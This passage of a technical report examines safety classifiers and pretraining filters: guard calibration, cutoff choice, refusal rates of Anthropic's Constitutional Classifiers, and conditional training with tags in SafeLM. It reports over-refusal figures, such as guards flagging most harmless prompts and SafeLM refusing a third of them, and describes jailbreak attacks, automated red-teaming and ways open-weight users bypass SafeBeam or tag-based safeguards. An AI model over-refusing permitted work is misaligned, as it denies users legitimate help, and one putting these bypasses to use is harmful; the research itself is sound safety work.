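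One of the seven datasets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. It is the closest of the seven to a setting where harm is rare, although real requests are rarely so misleading. On PHTest, WildGuard's ECE was 23.8% and Qwen3Guard 8B's was 23.5%, both well above their averages. With the cutoff at 0.5, WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of the prompts, and the small Granite model flagged 72%.

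Poor calibration can also make a decent classifier score very badly at a given cutoff. On a set of paired safe and unsafe answers, Google's ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9 out of 100 for precision averaged over all possible cutoffs, but its F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 was only 26.2. It ranked most of the unsafe answers above most of the safe ones, but gave nearly all of the unsafe answers scores below 0.5. A lower cutoff would have recovered much of the lost performance without extra computation.

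The usual fix is temperature scaling. The developer divides every score's log-odds by a constant, chosen so that the resulting probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. A constant above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5 without changing their order. Liu and colleagues found that this worked well for answers, but that contextual calibration worked better for prompts. Contextual calibration estimates a guard's overall bias towards one verdict and subtracts it, and it needs no labelled examples.

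*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an expected calibration error of 4.3% for a small guard that gives a score in one step, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. For a guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1, so moving the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.8 would change almost nothing. Requiring a false positive rate of 1% left that guard with only about a tenth of its recall. If the language models that developers prompt for labels behave the same way, developers have little room to choose between strict and lenient labeling, however carefully they weigh false positives against missed harmful material.

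Good calibration also shows which cases need another look. When Na's guard referred the half of the cases with its lowest confidence scores for review, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The cutoff for referring cases also has to work when the data changes. The guard in *UniGuard* (2026) defers when its confidence is low too, but without special training for calibration, its confidence scores were not stable across kinds of input.

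### When the test data is mostly harmful

TypeSafe trained its model Jev to give calibrated probabilities. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested it on prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack an AI application that reads it. Jev's ECE was 54%. At a cutoff of 0.5, it missed 64.9% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless texts. A conventional classifier from Meta had an ECE of 82%, which temperature scaling reduced to 57%, so Jev's calibration training gave it little advantage over this simple fix.

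Of the 47,611 test items, 88% were attacks, and Lan and colleagues warn against applying their calibration figures to ordinary use. The high share of attacks may explain some of Jev's error. The attacks it missed had an average score of 0.163. Nobody outside the company can know what mix of material Jev's scores are calibrated for, but if it is half harmful, correcting for 88% prevalence raises 0.163 to 0.59, which is above the cutoff.

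Costs are just as sensitive to the share of harmful inputs. Lan and colleagues set illustrative costs of 1 for a false positive, 100 for a false negative and 0.5 for a review by a larger model, which handled each classifier's uncertain cases. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the systems sent over 91% of all inputs to the reviewer, at a cost of 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking everything unread would have cost 0.12 per input, because only 12% of the test items were harmless. On ordinary data with 1% prevalence, blocking everything would cost 0.99 per input, about the same as the 1.00 for allowing everything.

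For GPT-5.5, the reviewer in that experiment, Lan and colleagues chose a very strict cutoff of 0.053 because it missed none of the attacks in their tuning data. That cutoff also flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts.

### The best F1 and the best result

In November 2026, *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tested Jev as a screen for chat prompts, using 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. On its own, Jev did best with a cutoff of 0.60, where its F1 on harmful prompts was 0.971. For Jev and the chat model together, the best cutoff was 0.74. The combined score counts a prompt as rejected if either Jev blocks it or the chat model declines it, and averages the F1 for harmful prompts with the F1 for harmless ones.

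The two optima differ partly because the second measure gives harmless prompts equal weight, and partly because the chat model answered only 73.2% of harmful prompts even without a filter. A guard in front of such a model can be more lenient than the cutoff that maximizes its F1, since the model will refuse some of the harmful prompts the guard misses.

Neither optimum accounts for how bad each kind of error is. If an operator will tolerate refusing 4% of harmless prompts, the cutoff is 0.765 and the system answers 4.6% of harmful prompts. At 10%, the cutoff falls to 0.51 and the system answers 2.4%. In the test, the lower cutoff prevented 16 answers to harmful prompts and caused 15 more wrongful refusals. At the same rates, in a set of 100,000 prompts of which 1% are harmful, it would prevent about 22 answers to harmful prompts and cause 5,940 more wrongful refusals, or about 270 for each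 answer prevented.

That figure is too pessimistic for real traffic, because the harmless prompts came from XSTest and were chosen to sound alarming (for example, "What is suicide?"). But a test set that is 74% harmful certainly makes the drawbacks of strict cutoffs look smaller than they will be in real use.

The chosen cutoff is also unreliable because there are so few harmless prompts. In a separate check, the experimenters used 60% of the prompts to pick a cutoff that refused at most 10% of the harmless ones. On the remaining prompts, the same cutoff refused 14% of the harmless ones.

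### What deployed classifiers cost harmless users

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) chose cutoffs without estimating prevalence or the harm from each kind of error. They set limits on false positives, then took the cutoffs that caught the most harmful requests within those limits. The classifiers could refuse at most 5% of single questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On longer WildChat conversations, they could add at most half a percentage point to the unguarded model's refusal rate. Such limits can be used at any prevalence, because the false positive rate depends only on the harmless requests. They still imply a ratio between the harm of missing a harmful request and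 the harm of refusing a harmless one, but the developers don't have to state it.

Refusal rates fell steeply over successive versions:

| System | Refusals | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version, 2025 | About 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Version for chemical weapons only, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
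| Production system, 2026 | 0.05% | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

Sharma and colleagues set the prototype's cutoffs for maximum protection, and they call the resulting refusal rate impractically high. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in the third row amounts to about 19 conversations out of 5,000. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this increase was not statistically significant.

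The last row comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. That overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% comes from a small sample and a system with different rules. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. An intermediate design refused 0.036%, less than the final one. The 0.05% is a share of all queries, so if some of the refused ones were dangerous, the false positive rate is lower.

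By any of these measures the recent rates are tiny next to those of training filters. The cutoff that Minder and colleagues used flagged 4.7% of documents at a precision below 40%, which means that it wrongly flagged at least 2.8% of the whole collection, more than fifty times the share of queries that Anthropic's system refuses. Part of the reason may be that users notice a refusal and complain, while nobody notices a missing web page. (Refusals that the chat model has learned in training come on top of the classifier's.)

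An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of the effect on people who work near the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues note that their chemical-weapons classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions, so the rise for chemists can be larger than the 0.38-point average across all users.

Much of the later system's efficiency comes from using two stages. A classifier that reads Claude's internal activations, which takes very little compute, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier that takes more. The final decision combines both scores, and fewer than 1% of the escalated exchanges end in a refusal. Anthropic explains that many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because it only escalates exchanges.

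This helps when harm is rare because the second check starts from a higher prevalence. Of the 100,000 documents, the strict cutoff flags 20,790, and 4.8% of those are harmful, compared with 1% of the full set. Suppose a second classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate then checks only the flagged documents. It confirms 891 of the 990 harmful ones and wrongly confirms 990 of the 19,800 harmless ones, so precision rises to 47%. The accepted data is 0.111% harmful, almost the same as with the lenient cutoff alone, but only 990 harmless documents are lost instead of 4,950.

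This assumes that the two classifiers' mistakes are independent. If the first misclassifies a safety data sheet, the second may well do the same, and the gain shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on the same conversations, the scores from two fine-tuned language model classifiers were more similar to each other than to the scores from the classifier that reads activations. They also found that combining the different kinds worked better than combining two of the same kind.

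## How the share of accepted material changes what the model imitates

In the example above, about 106 of every 100,000 documents accepted under the lenient cutoff were harmful. Korbak (2024) argues in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that language models have many of their faults because they imitate their training text, including its harmful parts.

The reason they imitate it lies in the loss. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of document *x* in the data and *m*(*x*) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is −Σ *p*(*x*) log *m*(*x*), which splits into two parts. One is the unpredictability of the data itself, which no model can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model is from the data:

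D(*p* ‖ *m*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log (*p*(*x*) / *m*(*x*))

It is zero only when *m* equals *p*. An ideal model with unlimited data would therefore write each kind of text exactly as often as it appears in the data. If 1% of the data is harmful, 1% of what the model writes unprompted is harmful too.

### What filtering does to the data

Suppose a filter has an acceptance rate of *q*. The shares of the accepted documents add up to *q*, so dividing each by *q* makes them add up to 1 again. The model now imitates a new distribution, *p*₊:

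*p*₊(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q* if *x* is accepted, and 0 otherwise

The ratio *p*₊(*x*)/*p*(*x*) is 1/*q* for every accepted document, so the divergence from the original data is simple to work out:

D(*p*₊ ‖ *p*) = Σ *p*₊(*x*) log (1/*q*) = log (1/*q*)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

| Acceptance rate | Each accepted document becomes | Divergence | Documents needed to spot the filter |
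|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 times as likely | 0.014 bits | 459 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 times as likely | 0.15 bits | 44 |
| 0.5 | twice as likely | 1 bit | 7 |
| 0.1 | ten times as likely | 3.3 bits | 2 |

The last column shows how many acceptable documents in a row a reader must see for the odds that their source is filtered to reach 100 to 1, starting from even odds. Each acceptable document multiplies the odds by 1/*q*. The filtered data looks almost the same as the original at an acceptance rate of 0.99, but clearly different at 0.1.

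The divergence depends only on the share of the data the filter rejects. Removing the most abusive tenth gives a divergence of 0.15 bits, and so does removing all the medicine, if medicine makes up a tenth. The change is also hard to see in the loss, because 0.15 bits spread over a 1,000-token document is 0.00015 bits per token.

Many other distributions contain no rejected text, including the output of a model that always writes the same polite sentence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that *p*₊ is the one closest to the original, *p*. For any distribution *r* with no rejected text, D(*r* ‖ *p*) = D(*r* ‖ *p*₊) + log (1/*q*). Since D(*r* ‖ *p*₊) is never negative and is zero only when *r* equals *p*₊, log (1/*q*) is the smallest change that removes everything the filter rejects. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) gives a version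 of this proof for single tokens.

Using the same label as a reward can give a different result. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to get more reward, and a model that repeats one acceptable answer gets as much as one that varies its acceptable answers. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and in theory the best distribution approaches *p*₊ as the penalty shrinks. But a real model can't represent every distribution, so training may produce a different one. In a toy example with five possible answers, Dymetman compares a model that gives acceptable answers 93% of the time, in their original proportions, with one that gives acceptable answers 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. When the penalty is small enough, the repetitive model scores higher overall.

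### Conditional training has the same target

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of documents with the acceptable tag is

*p*(*x* | acceptable) = *p*(*x*) × P(acceptable | *x*) / *q*

The classifier either accepts or rejects each document, so P(acceptable | *x*) is 1 or 0, and the result is *p*₊ again. Given the acceptable tag, an ideal conditionally trained model therefore has the same output distribution as an ideal filtered model. It has also learned the distribution of the rejected text, *p*(*x*)/(1 − *q*), which it follows when given the other tag. Mixing the two distributions in proportions *q* and 1 − *q* gives the original data distribution, so without a tag the model writes harmful text as often as it would if trained on the same data without labels.

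According to *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), when there is no tag, the model in effect estimates the probability of each possible label from the preceding text at each token, then averages its predictions for those labels, weighted by their probabilities. Anyone who writes the preceding text can therefore shift the estimate, for instance by making a prompt read like an abusive forum thread. A tag supplied by the developer makes the estimate unnecessary, as long as the model gives the tag enough weight when the text suggests a different label.

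The two methods also differ after a harmful prompt. If no accepted document begins like the prompt, the formula for the filtered model's next token is 0/0, so the theory makes no prediction. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) warns that filtering can leave a model unable to handle unsafe inputs. Tagging whole documents has the same problem, because an acceptable tag never comes before such an opening. But a model trained on the tagged documents has read similar text and may be able to work out what a harmless continuation would look like.

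### How much a label can tell the model

A tag is useful in training only if it helps the model predict the text. As Castillo and colleagues show, it can lower the best achievable loss only by the information it adds to what the model could already infer from the context. For a label with two values, that is at most the label's entropy:

H(*q*) = *q* log (1/*q*) + (1 − *q*) log (1/(1 − *q*))

The first logarithm is the information in an acceptable tag, log (1/*q*) as before, and the second is the information in an unacceptable tag.

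| Acceptance rate | Acceptable tag | Unacceptable tag | Average, H(*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

When 99% of documents are tagged acceptable, a model that ignored the acceptable tag would predict acceptable text almost as well as one that used it, so training does little to teach the model what the tag means. Over 80% of the information the tags carry comes from the 1 document in 100 tagged unacceptable. Castillo and colleagues condition their model on hundreds of features of the upcoming text and discard any feature that is active in more than half of text segments.

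When the acceptable tag is rare, each one is informative, but the model sees few examples of what it stands for. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) analyses agents that learn from records of past behaviour tagged with the reward it earned. Its guarantees hold only if the tag the agent will later receive is common enough in every situation. Low-reward records can still help if the agent generalises from one tag to another.

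Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Introspective X Training*, using five tags that rated quality, not safety. In one collection of computer code, only about 3.5% of documents received the top tag. A model prompted with that tag solved 36.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 37.5% with no tag and 44.8% with the second-lowest tag. The researchers attribute this to the content of the top group, which was repetitive and narrow in style, so rarity may not be the only cause.

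They also found that tags helped less when the data was already good. Tags raised the average score by 5.6 points when a model was trained from scratch, but by only 0.8 points when it was fine-tuned on a heavily filtered dataset. On another fine-tuning dataset, replacing the individual scores with rankings from pairwise comparisons, a method meant for data whose scores bunch together, added a further 0.7 points. Both results fit the idea that a tag needs contrast to be useful, although fine-tuning differs from pretraining in many other ways.

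An acceptance rate of 0.5 gives the label a full bit of information, but that doesn't make it the ideal rate. If 3% of documents are harmful and the cutoff rejects half of all documents, at least 94% of the rejected documents are harmless, so the label mostly describes something other than harm.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

The formulas use the labels that the classifier gave, right or wrong. In the invented table of 10,000 documents in the first section, the filter accepted 9,500, of which 60 were harmful. In general, the harmful share of the accepted text is

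prevalence × (1 − recall) / *q*

which here is 0.03 × 0.2 / 0.95, or 0.63%. An ideal model that imitates the accepted text writes harmful text 0.63% of the time, down from 3% without the filter. More training data labelled in the same way brings a real model closer to 0.63%, not to zero. The same goes for a conditionally trained model given the acceptable tag.

The effect of false positives depends on how they are spread across topics. If the classifier wrongly rejects harmless documents at random, the remaining ones keep their relative frequencies and the developer loses only some data. If the mistakes concentrate on one topic, that topic's share of the accepted text shrinks. Suppose the classifier accepts 95% of all documents. Nursing advice makes up 2% of the documents, all of it harmless, and the classifier rejects 40% of it. Its share of the accepted text is then 2% × 0.6 / 0.95, or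 about 1.3%. A conditionally trained model learns this smaller share for the acceptable tag, as if nursing were a partly unacceptable subject.

The same table shows how much of a label's information is about harm. At an acceptance rate of 95%, the label carries 0.286 bits per document, but only 0.092 bits, about a third, help to tell whether the document is truly harmful. If the classifier decides from the text alone, the remaining two thirds reflect other features of the text that affect its decision, and a model can learn these just as well.

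### Quantilizers and harms that nobody scored

A filter for one harm can make another more common. A limit on this effect comes from work on a different problem, how an AI agent should choose its actions. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score may find one that scores well only because the score leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, where it might cause a crash if it simply maximised its winnings. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative. It ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as those a person might take, by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

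The quantilizer's distribution is *p*(*x*)/*q* on the top fraction and zero elsewhere, just like that of a filter that keeps the best-scoring share *q* of the data. Let *c*(*x*) be any cost that the score overlooks, as long as it is never negative. Then

Σ *p*₊(*x*) *c*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*x*) *c*(*x*)

because no document becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. Choosing from the top 10% costs at most ten times as much, on average, as choosing from the whole base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

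Suppose a filter rejects rude text, and 1% of the original documents contain medical falsehoods, all worded politely enough that the filter accepts them. These documents make up 1.1% of the accepted text if the filter accepts 90% of the originals, 2% if it accepts 50%, and 10% if it accepts 10%. This is an argument for lenient cutoffs, separate from the one about lost knowledge, but the example is the worst case. If the falsehoods were often rude, the filter would make them rarer.

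The guarantee limits only harm, not the loss of benefits. The essay *when to use quantilization* points out that if the effects the score overlooks can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only imitating the whole base distribution (*q* = 1) offers any guarantee. For example, a filter might remove replies that correct medical falsehoods because those replies quote offensive claims, and the guarantee does not limit that loss.

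MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Labeling each sentence separately creates the same problem. If 90% of sentences are acceptable, independently of one another, only 12% of 20-sentence documents are acceptable throughout. Requiring all 20 sentences to be acceptable can therefore make a harm that the labels miss up to 8.2 times as common, compared with up to 1.11 times for a single label that accepts 90% of the material.

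### What the formulas leave out

An ideal model would give rejected text a probability of zero, but a real one generalises from limited data. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, note that standard fine-tuning never reduces the probability of any text to exactly zero. They also prove that, if P ≠ NP (an unproved conjecture about computation), no ordinary language model can exactly match the accepted distribution for some filters. A close match is still useful, by a bound in *ThinkSafe* (2026). If a model's divergence from the accepted distribution is δ bits, the filter would accept its text at least 2^(−δ) of the time, which is 96.6% when δ is 0.05.

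Generalisation can also undermine the filter, because a model might combine facts from several harmless chemistry pages into a method that none of them describes. Korbak and colleagues argue that removing unacceptable text makes the data less diverse, which can make a model less robust. The formulas treat all rejected documents alike, so they can't show which ones would have been useful.

The formulas also don't show which of several correlated traits a model will associate with a tag. When Cui and colleagues prompted one of their models with the top quality tag, it gave functions the wrong name in 58.3% of its answers to a programming test, against 3.9% with no tag. It tended to use longer, more descriptive names, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" instead of "find_Volume". The test calls each function by its expected name, so the score fell from 49.6% to 21.8%. When the prompt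 supplied the name, the top tag raised the score from 52.1% to 59.4%. Function names were not among the five qualities that determined the tag. A model could likewise associate a safety tag with a formal tone or a particular dialect.

Finally, the theory assumes an endless supply of new text. Developers often have a fixed token budget, and a strict filter may leave too little text to fill it. Korbak and colleagues repeated the accepted documents to make up the difference. If the budget equals the size of the original data, the model trains on each accepted document 1/*q* times, which is twice at an acceptance rate of 0.5 and ten times at 0.1. Repetition doesn't change the distribution, but it adds no new information, and the model may start to memorise the documents.

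Cui and colleagues tested whether to discard weaker material or keep it with a tag. They trained on mathematical text for up to eight passes, using only the top quality group or adding the groups below it, each with its own tag. For the same amount of computation, adding the weaker groups gave better results, and the advantage grew with more computation. This favours keeping and tagging weaker text when the aim is to improve the skill it contains, since even a clumsy proof contains mathematics. The result may not apply to a page of insults, which may contain little that a developer wants the model to learn.

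## Conditional training: keeping unacceptable text but marking it

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested whether a language model could train on insults, phone numbers and untidy code without reproducing them. Filtering would have kept such text out, but they expected it to cost the model useful skills. Conditional training keeps the text and works in five steps:

1. Split each document into sentences (or lines, for program code) and score each piece.
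2. Put a "good" tag in front of every piece that meets the cutoff and a "bad" tag in front of every other piece.
3. Leave a random 1% of the pieces untagged.
4. Train on everything with the usual loss.
5. To generate text, start with the good tag and set the probability of the bad tag to zero.

The last step is necessary because the model learns to predict the tags along with the text. Without it, the model would write a new tag before each sentence, and some would be bad tags. For code, the researchers let the model write further good tags and deleted them afterwards. Leaving 1% of the training text untagged made the models slightly better at predicting ordinary text, which has no tags between its sentences, and hardly changed the amount of unwanted output.

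### What tagging achieved in small models

The models were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters each, the same as the smallest GPT-2. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens of general text or Python code. An automatic scorer defined each of the three tasks. Detoxify, a classifier for abusive comments, estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. A second program searched for personal information such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and a third counted violations of Python's style guide.

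Text from the conditionally trained model had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, about 13 times lower than the ordinarily trained model's 0.0141. The conditional model's score was still falling when training ended. The same scorers assigned the training tags and scored the generated text, so a model got credit for matching their mistakes. Welbl and colleagues had already shown that after a model is trained on a toxicity score, that score can differ greatly from human judgement.

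Korbak and colleagues measured general ability mainly by comparing each model's predictions with those of GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model, or, for code, its relative Codex. Conditional training gave the best trade-off between general ability and unwanted output for toxicity. In the other two tasks, personal information and code style, no other method beat it on both measures. Filtering reduced general ability more than any other method in those two tasks, although the filtered model wrote the tidiest code.

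Other tests of ability showed smaller differences. In his thesis, Korbak fine-tuned the toxicity models on eight language-understanding tasks. The ordinary model averaged 72.1, the conditional one 71.4 and the filtered one 71.0, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7. On the programming test HumanEval, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. How much filtering reduces ability depends heavily on the measure used, and the comparison with GPT-3 favours models trained the way GPT-3 was.

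The researchers also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, it wrote new prompts using the most effective earlier ones as examples. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, while the most effective one against the conditional model reached 0.16. But the attacks on every model were still improving after the tenth round, so more effort would probably have raised both figures.

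Tagging from the start worked better than adding tags later. On personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth.

### Why a strict cutoff suits tagging

Korbak and colleagues tried several cutoffs for both conditional training and filtering. A stricter cutoff has a different effect on each. In conditional training, it changes some good tags to bad ones, but the model still trains on the same text. In filtering, it removes documents, so the model repeats the remaining ones more often. They chose the cutoffs that best combined little unwanted output with predictions close to GPT-3's:

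| Task | A sentence or line gets the good tag if it has | The filter keeps a document if it averages |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | A score of at most 0.00056 | A score below 0.00078 |
| Personal information | No detected items | Under about one item per 3,500 characters |
| Code style | No detected violations | Under about one violation per 420 characters |

The chosen cutoff was stricter for tagging than for filtering on all three tasks. The cutoffs aren't fully comparable, because tags apply to sentences and the filter applies to whole documents. For example, a filter with a cutoff of zero would discard a long biography because it contains its subject's name. Still, the pattern is consistent with false positives doing less harm under tagging.

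For personal information and code style, the cutoff was zero, so a single detection, such as one misplaced space in a line of code, was enough for a bad tag. The toxicity cutoff was nearly as strict. A sentence with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being toxic, by Detoxify's estimate, got the bad tag, although almost anyone would call it harmless.

A strict cutoff makes the tag more informative, though it seems an odd way to teach a model about abuse. A cutoff of 0.5 would have put the good tag on nearly all the text, and a tag that common gives a model very little information (the log (1/*q*) of the previous section). A strict cutoff may also narrow what the model writes after the good tag. Text from the conditional models was somewhat less varied than text from the ordinary ones.

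Developers don't have to tag all of their pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues point out that Google tagged only a fraction of the data for PaLM 2, a much larger model from 2023, and still reduced its toxicity.

### A tag that the model predicts

In 2025, Maini and colleagues applied tagging to a larger model, the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM, and combined it with other measures. Using the 0-to-5 harm scores described in the first section, they had a language model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 as lectures, podcasts and other explanatory text. For example, one web page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching happened. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, and then into essays on the ethics of harmful requests.

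The training data contains only one tag, which marks potentially unsafe content and never appears in safe text. In an unsafe passage, the tag appears at random positions that make up 5% of the length, so a 1,000-token passage contains about 50 tags. The model learns to predict the tag wherever the text looks harmful.

A procedure called SafeBeam uses those predictions when the model writes. It keeps several candidate continuations at once and extends each by one token. It then scores each candidate for harm, using the model's own probability that the tag comes next. It discards the half with the highest scores, keeps the most likely continuations among the rest, and repeats. The cutoff is relative, so SafeBeam discards half of the candidates even when all of them are harmless.

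To see what each measure contributed, Maini and colleagues trained a series of models and gave each the same kind of safety fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned each one again on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but tend to weaken a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model then complied with:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
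|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Adding refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Adding essays on ethics | 23.0% |
| Adding the tag, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Used on its own, the strictest cutoff, which keeps only text that scored 0, made the model comply slightly more often. According to the researchers, a model that never trains on harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. That may be part of the reason, but it isn't true in general. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining and could still train the resulting models to behave as intended on medical questions.

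The attack success rate is also a poor measure of what a model knows. A model can agree to explain how to make a poison and then give a method that wouldn't work. Strict filtering may therefore leave a model more willing to help with something dangerous but less able to.

The tag and SafeBeam brought the largest single improvement, 14.6 percentage points. Without the mathematics fine-tuning, the differences almost disappeared. The model trained on unfiltered data complied with 1.6% of harmful requests, and the model trained with the full recipe complied with none. So the pretraining measures mainly helped the safe behaviour survive later training.

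Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only during fine-tuning. The attack success rate after the mathematics problems was then about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tag was added in pretraining. The model with the late tag had gone through standard pretraining, without the rewritten text and refusals, so the tag's timing can explain only part of the gap. They also compared tagging 3%, 5% and 10% of positions in unsafe passages, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. That experiment did not vary the harm score at which a passage counted as unsafe.

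The recipe may increase over-refusal. Maini and colleagues found no increase on 300 harmless prompts that sound harmful. Minder and colleagues later tested SafeLM on other prompts, and it refused 33.2% of the harmless ones, about twice as many as their own models. Fine-tuning SafeLM's base model on their data instead cut this to 17.3%, but more attacks then succeeded.

### When to start

If tags work better in pretraining than in fine-tuning, the next question is how early in pretraining to introduce them. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same recipe and a model of the same size. They pretrained on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Each model trained only on safe text until then, so the model that never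 got these measures was trained only on filtered data.

The best starting point depended on how the model would later generate text. With SafeBeam, models did best when the tags were present from the start. With ordinary sampling, the safest models began with safe text and got the other measures after 20% or 60% of training. After the mathematics fine-tuning, starting at 20% was about the best. The filtered model was the least safe before fine-tuning, in line with the earlier result for text that scored 0.

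This pattern didn't hold when the researchers optimised a string of characters to break each model's refusals. Against that attack, SafeBeam worked much better when tagging started 20% or 60% of the way through training than when it started at the beginning. A developer who expects determined attackers might therefore choose a different schedule from a developer who worries about plain harmful requests.

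Sam and colleagues suggest that early tags give SafeBeam a more reliable association between the tag and harmful text. Their measurements of the models' internal activations support this, since a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text most cleanly in the models that had tags from the start. For ordinary sampling, they suggest a model benefits from learning general language first, but they have no direct evidence.

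A later start also means less rewritten text and fewer refusals and tags in total. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of this material. That doesn't quite follow, since a moderate amount could be better than either a small or a large one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give models the same amount at different points in training.

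Starting early didn't make the models less capable:

| Measures start after | Average of seven ability tests | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of tokens | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The averages hardly differ, but the model trained with the measures from the start answered twice as many factual questions as the filtered one. Rewriting may have preserved facts that the filter removed. Sam and colleagues offer another explanation: models learn efficiently from any well-written synthetic text.

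Minder and colleagues, who inserted comments that are similar to tags but longer, also found that the best timing depends on the aim. Adding the comments only in the last stage of pretraining made models at least as resistant to jailbreaks as adding them from the start. But only comments added from the start helped models choose well in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. Their advantage over late comments grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in one with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. Sam and colleagues tested timing at the smaller size, so their results may not hold for large models.

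They also varied which documents got a comment. Normally, they commented on the harmful documents and an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10% of the collection. Commenting on only the harmful documents, or only the harmless ones, made the model worse at following its written values and at resisting jailbreaks. SafeLM's tag appears only in harmful text, but a warning tag can't express approval the way a comment can.

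In another variant, the model learned from the comments but not from the harmful text around them, and most of the improvement in following the written values disappeared. This is some of the best evidence for keeping unacceptable text in training, although it comes from the smaller model and a multiple-choice test.

### The knowledge is still there

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic object that tagged text still teaches the model what it contains. This is true by design, because the loss includes every token, and Korbak and colleagues present it as an advantage. Whether it matters depends on how much damage a single leak can do.

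Take a user who makes 25 attempts to get a harmful answer, and suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 8.4%, the rate for the full SafeLM recipe. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.916²⁵, or 89%. At the 38.8% rate of the model trained on unfiltered data, success is practically certain. If every harmful answer does a small amount of damage, the recipe prevents more than three quarters of it. If one answer is enough for a disaster, the recipe barely helps. (Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time, so 89% is only an illustration.)

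The objection has little force for insults. Someone who wants an insult can write one, and the main harm comes from abuse that people didn't ask for. If a model rarely produces abuse unprompted, most of that harm is avoided, even if a determined user can still provoke it. Training on abuse also helps a model recognise it, for instance when moderating a forum. The objection is even weaker for code style, because a programming assistant has to read untidy code to fix it.

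For methods of making chemical or biological weapons, the objection is decisive. One correct answer to the wrong person could be catastrophic, and no tagging experiment has come close to a low enough failure rate. The objection is even stronger for models whose weights anyone can download. SafeBeam is a way of running the model, so a user who has the weights can leave it out. Without it, the attack success rate in the experiment above was 23.0%. A user could also put the bad tag at the start of a prompt to a model trained by the 2023 method and get the text the developer wanted to avoid.

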